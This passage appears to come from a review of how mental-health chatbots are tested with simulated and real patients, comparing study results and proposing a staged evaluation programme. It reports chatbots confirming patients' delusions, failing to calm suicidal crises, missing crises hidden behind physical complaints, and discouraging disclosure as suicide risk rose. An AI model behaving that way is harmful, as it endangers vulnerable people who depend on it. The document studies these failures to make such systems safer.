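Interview length changed even more than the scores. The trained chatbot typically took 16 turns with a simulated patient and 60 with a psychiatrist, while the untrained one took eight with both. If both tests count turns the same way, UPSD4's limit of 20 would have let the trained chatbot finish most of its simulated interviews but cut off most of those with psychiatrists. A turn limit that seems long enough in simulation needs checking with people before anyone relies on the diagnosis rate.

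*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* comes closest to testing one chatbot on simulated and real patients. Psychologists rated its interviewer, PsyCIRA, and a directly prompted model with both simulated patients and adult volunteers:

| Quality of the interview | Simulated patients: PsyCIRA | Simulated patients: direct prompting | Volunteers: PsyCIRA | Volunteers: direct prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
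| Overall (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.73 | 3.83 | 3.75 |
| Communication skills (0 to 3) | 2.62 | 2.39 | 2.65 | 2.51 |

PsyCIRA scored higher overall with both groups, but its lead shrank from 0.25 points with simulated patients to 0.08 with volunteers. The two interviewers were about equally thorough in asking about symptoms in simulation, while direct prompting scored slightly higher on thoroughness with the volunteers (3.68 against 3.53). These are small differences between different groups of people, so chance could explain some of them, but the overall pattern matches Schmidgall and colleagues' finding that the better system stays ahead by a smaller margin.

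The volunteers had not come to a clinic for help, and no clinician interviewed them independently. So neither this study nor the one by Schmidgall and colleagues tested the same chatbot on both simulated patients and psychiatric patients whom clinicians had independently interviewed and diagnosed. That comparison would show how far to trust simulated results, and combining two studies of different chatbots can't replace it.

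Simulated patients may also be easier to diagnose than real ones. For the same project, two psychology experts interviewed 30 of the simulated patients, and their first diagnosis was the intended one in 29 cases. In the DSM-5 field trials, two clinicians who interviewed the same real patient often disagreed about depression. The measures and the mix of disorders differ, so these results can't show exactly how large the gap is. But a chatbot that interviewed as well as these experts could diagnose nearly every simulated patient correctly and still disagree with a clinician about many real patients.

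### Chatbots that interviewed people with a diagnosis

In *Generative AI-assisted clinical interviewing of mental health* (Sikström, Boehme and colleagues, 2025), a GPT-4 chatbot interviewed 303 people recruited online. Of these, 248 reported that a clinician had diagnosed them with at least one of nine mental disorders, and 55 were healthy controls. The chatbot started with open questions, formed a hypothesis about which disorder the person might have, and then went through the criteria for that disorder one by one. Sikström and colleagues compared its conclusions with the participants' reported diagnoses and with questionnaires they had completed for an earlier study.

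For depression, the chatbot's sensitivity was 0.74 and its specificity 0.45, so it found depression in more than half of the people who had not reported being diagnosed with it. The PHQ-9 did about as well (0.66 and 0.43). Many of the people without a reported diagnosis of depression had another disorder, and some may have been depressed without knowing it, so the true specificity could be higher. The participants could also have told the chatbot their diagnosis, which would make its sensitivity look better than it was.

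The paper gives a kappa of 0.54 for the chatbot's agreement with reported diagnoses of depression. But 193 of the 303 people reported a diagnosis, and at that rate the published sensitivity and specificity imply a kappa of about 0.2. At least one of these figures must be wrong or describe something else, so the level of agreement is uncertain.

About 57% of participants found the interview very or extremely empathic, and 72% found it very or extremely relevant. Good ratings and weak specificity can evidently occur together, as they did with the doctor chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2023.

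*Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, a systematic review, reports more encouraging results, with sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.93 and specificities of 0.80 to 0.96 for generative models that screened for depression and anxiety or classified cases. These ranges come from only a handful of studies. Also, when a model classifies a case from supplied text, someone else has already got the person to talk, so the result doesn't show whether the model could do that itself.

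In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, three mental-health experts created and acted ten patients with depression, and ChatGPT-4o scored transcripts of the interviews on a 21-item depression scale. Its total scores were very reliable (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.99 for the experts), but agreement was perfect on only two items for ChatGPT, compared with 11 for the experts. This is useful evidence about how well ChatGPT scores an interview that someone else has conducted, but the study didn't test how well it conducts one.

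### Testing whether five chatbots keep their ranking

A developer often needs only to know which of several chatbots to take further, and a simulation can be useful for that even if all its scores are too high. To check, the developer tests the same chatbots with people and compares the two rankings. Suppose five chatbots each interview simulated patients and then 100 real ones, and the score is how often a chatbot names the correct severity class. For the real patients, the correct class is the one that a clinician gave after a separate interview. These figures are invented:

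| Chatbot | Simulated patients | Real patients | Simulated rank | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 61% | 1 | 2 |
| B | 78% | 63% | 2 | 1 |
| C | 74% | 52% | 3 | 4 |
| D | 70% | 55% | 4 | 3 |
| E | 51% | 30% | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders match:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here *d* is the difference between a chatbot's two ranks and *n* is the number of chatbots. Four chatbots have ranks that differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

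Five chatbots can be ranked in only 120 orders, and eight of those match the simulated order with a ρ of 0.8 or more. A simulation with no predictive value would therefore score 0.8 or more about 7% of the time. Chatbot E also accounts for much of the correlation. Without it, ρ falls to 0.6, and such a simulation would score at least that about 21% of the time. The writing task of Dou and colleagues had the same problem, because two weak models stood out from the rest.

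The scores from real patients are uncertain too. With 100 patients per chatbot, the 95% interval for A's score minus B's runs from about −15 to 11 points, so the simulated ranking may still be correct. Detecting a true difference of 2 points reliably would take more than 9,000 patients per chatbot. The developer would do better to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and treat smaller ones as ties.

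E is clearly worse than the others with real patients, as it was in simulation. The interval for its gap behind C, the next worst, is 9 to 35 points. The developer can reasonably use this simulation to discard a chatbot as poor as E, but should use people to choose among the other four.

The scores themselves are 15 to 22 points lower with real patients than with simulated ones, and you couldn't predict that drop from the ranking. A clinic that expected chatbot A to be right about 82% of its patients would find that it was right about 61% of them.

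### Finding dangerous failures before patients do

The case for simulation is strongest where testing with real people would be dangerous or take too long. If a chatbot makes a certain mistake in one conversation in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It would be irresponsible to let an untried chatbot talk to 3,000 suicidal people, but 3,000 simulated sessions would cost roughly $150 to $450 at the prices Sabour and colleagues reported.

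A failure in simulation is easier to interpret than a success. If a chatbot tells a simulated patient in crisis to get some rest, it might give the same advice to a real person who wrote something similar. If it never gives that advice, it may only be because the simulated patients never wrote anything that would have prompted it.

Testers can create patients whom they would rarely meet. Schmidgall and colleagues wrote 256 scenarios in which patients concealed a crisis, invented symptoms or pressed for an unsafe prescription. Their trained chatbot failed to send patients in acute danger to urgent care in 12.9% of the scenarios, compared with 30.5% for the untrained one. In many of these failures, the patient hid the crisis behind physical complaints. Because the scenarios were designed to make the chatbot fail, the 12.9% is not an estimate of its failure rate in a clinic. But the developers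 now know what to fix and can rerun the same scenarios afterwards.

Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, used simulation to look for harm that builds up over several therapy sessions. They ran 369 sessions between 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder and six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character AI. In some sessions, an agent confirmed a patient's delusions or failed to calm a suicidal crisis.

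Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers cannot reveal this kind of harm, because a person playing a patient isn't really affected by the conversation. Their simulated patients have ratings for hopelessness and nine other psychological states, which the language model updates after each message from the therapist. Between sessions, a model writes an account of the patient's week and determines whether the patient relapsed, dropped out of treatment or attempted suicide.

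A chatbot can't harm a simulated patient. If the simulated patient attempts suicide after a session, that is a language model's prediction of what would happen to such a person, and the researchers had already linked hopelessness to suicide when they designed the system. The attempt is a good reason for a clinician to read the transcript, but it can't show how many real patients the chatbot would harm.

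Therapy can ease symptoms or make them worse, and it can also make people dependent on it or strain their relationships. These effects develop over weeks or months, so a study of a therapy chatbot has to follow real people to measure them.

Simulation also spares people who are unwell the work of evaluating a chatbot. Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment*, point out that low energy and motivation make it hard for people with depression to take part in long evaluations. They had a GPT-4o chatbot give 48 simulated young people with depression a first session of behavioural activation, a treatment that helps people plan enjoyable or meaningful activities. Ten psychotherapists, most of them still in clinical training, then rated the conversations.

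The therapists gave the chatbot 4.94 out of 7 overall and found specific faults that the developers could correct. In three conversations it never discussed what might get in the way of the plan. It also accepted an evening nap as an activity, although the therapist thought the patient would probably just stay in bed. In one conversation it did not ask how serious the patient's low mood was.

The simulated patients were the weak part, scoring 3.75 out of 7 for authenticity. The therapists' main complaint was that the patients accepted suggestions too readily, as simulated patients often do. Patients with a negative attitude to chatbots seemed more authentic than those with a positive one (4.16 against 3.30), so making simulated patients more negative about chatbots may be an easy improvement.

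For safety, 44 of the 48 conversations got the top rating and none scored below 5. This is somewhat reassuring, but with a sample of only 48, the true rate of unsafe conversations could still be as high as about 6%, even with simulated patients who hardly resisted.

### A programme in four stages

Simulation makes most sense as the first stage of a longer programme. Each stage exposes people to more risk than the one before, so the chatbot should have to earn its way forward:

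| Stage | The question it answers | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Does the chatbot work with a wide range of scripted patients, including dangerous cases? | It misses a plain statement of suicidal intent, and goes on doing so in new cases after a correction |
| Clinicians acting as patients | Does it still work when people improvise? | Its lead over a simpler system disappears, or clinicians consider its handling of a crisis unsafe |
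| Supervised real users | Do people tell it what they tell a clinician, and can staff step in when it makes a mistake? | It misses a crisis that the supervising clinician recognises, or help arrives too late |
| Comparative trial | Are people better off than with the existing service? | They come to more harm, or an early analysis rules out a worthwhile benefit |

*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the second stage. In it, 43 mental-health professionals and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven risk factors for suicide, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, one at a time. The participants put each risk factor into their own words and rated the model's replies, 829 in total. The more risk factors a client had revealed, the less likely the model was to invite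 them to keep talking.

A person in danger could take this as rejection, and a test of only the first reply would have missed it. Judd and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-2-32b, and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, so other chatbots may behave differently. Their clinicians also differ from the people most likely to turn to a chatbot in a crisis, which is why a third stage is necessary.

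In the third stage, half of the participants should have their separate interviews with clinicians before they talk to the chatbot, because telling someone about a problem once may make it easier to mention again. If everyone talked to the chatbot first, the clinicians could seem better at getting patients to disclose problems than they are.

Supervision requires someone to be available during the interview. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, 113 interviews with volunteers were either completed or cut short by the system, and six of them triggered a safety stop. The chatbot then showed a message about where to get help and flagged the session for a person to review. The saved records don't show how quickly anyone responded or whether they followed up. Researchers studying more seriously ill people should expect more safety stops and record both the response time and any follow-up.

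The DECIDE-AI guideline, which Steenstra and colleagues cite, also recommends evaluating medical AI in stages, with attention to safety and to how people use the system. Bean and colleagues urge developers, policymakers and regulators to make tests with human users a basis for any decision to deploy. Following these recommendations does not by itself satisfy any law, so a developer needs to ask the regulator in each country what evidence it requires, preferably before designing the third stage.

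The fourth stage could test UPSD4's central claim. Researchers would tell everyone that they are being assessed for depression, then randomly assign them to the full chatbot or to a version that asks the same questions plainly and kindly. A clinician who doesn't know which version each person used would then interview them. The researchers would mainly compare what share of the symptoms found by the clinician each version had also found, and how many symptoms it had recorded wrongly. People may hide the same things from the clinician and the chatbot, so the researchers should also ask them afterwards, in an anonymous questionnaire, what they held back.

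Such a trial would have to be large. If half of the people with suicidal thoughts admit them to the plain version and 60% admit them to UPSD4, the trial would need about 385 people with suicidal thoughts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one participant in five has such thoughts, that means nearly 4,000 participants in total. Recruiting in clinics, where suicidal thoughts are more common, would reduce the number but miss people too ashamed to go to one.

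Even then, more disclosure would establish only the second link. To find out whether people benefit, the researchers would have to follow them for several months and record who received treatment, whether their depression improved and whether anyone came to harm. The same trial should include a comparison with ordinary care. In *Technology-mediated screening interviews for youth mental health*, young people talked to a chatbot, a robot or a psychiatrist, and four experts in child psychiatry then rated videos of the interviews, mostly favourably. A trial of UPSD4 could make a similar comparison but would need to measure what happened to the patients, because experts can't tell from a video whether an interview led to anything useful.
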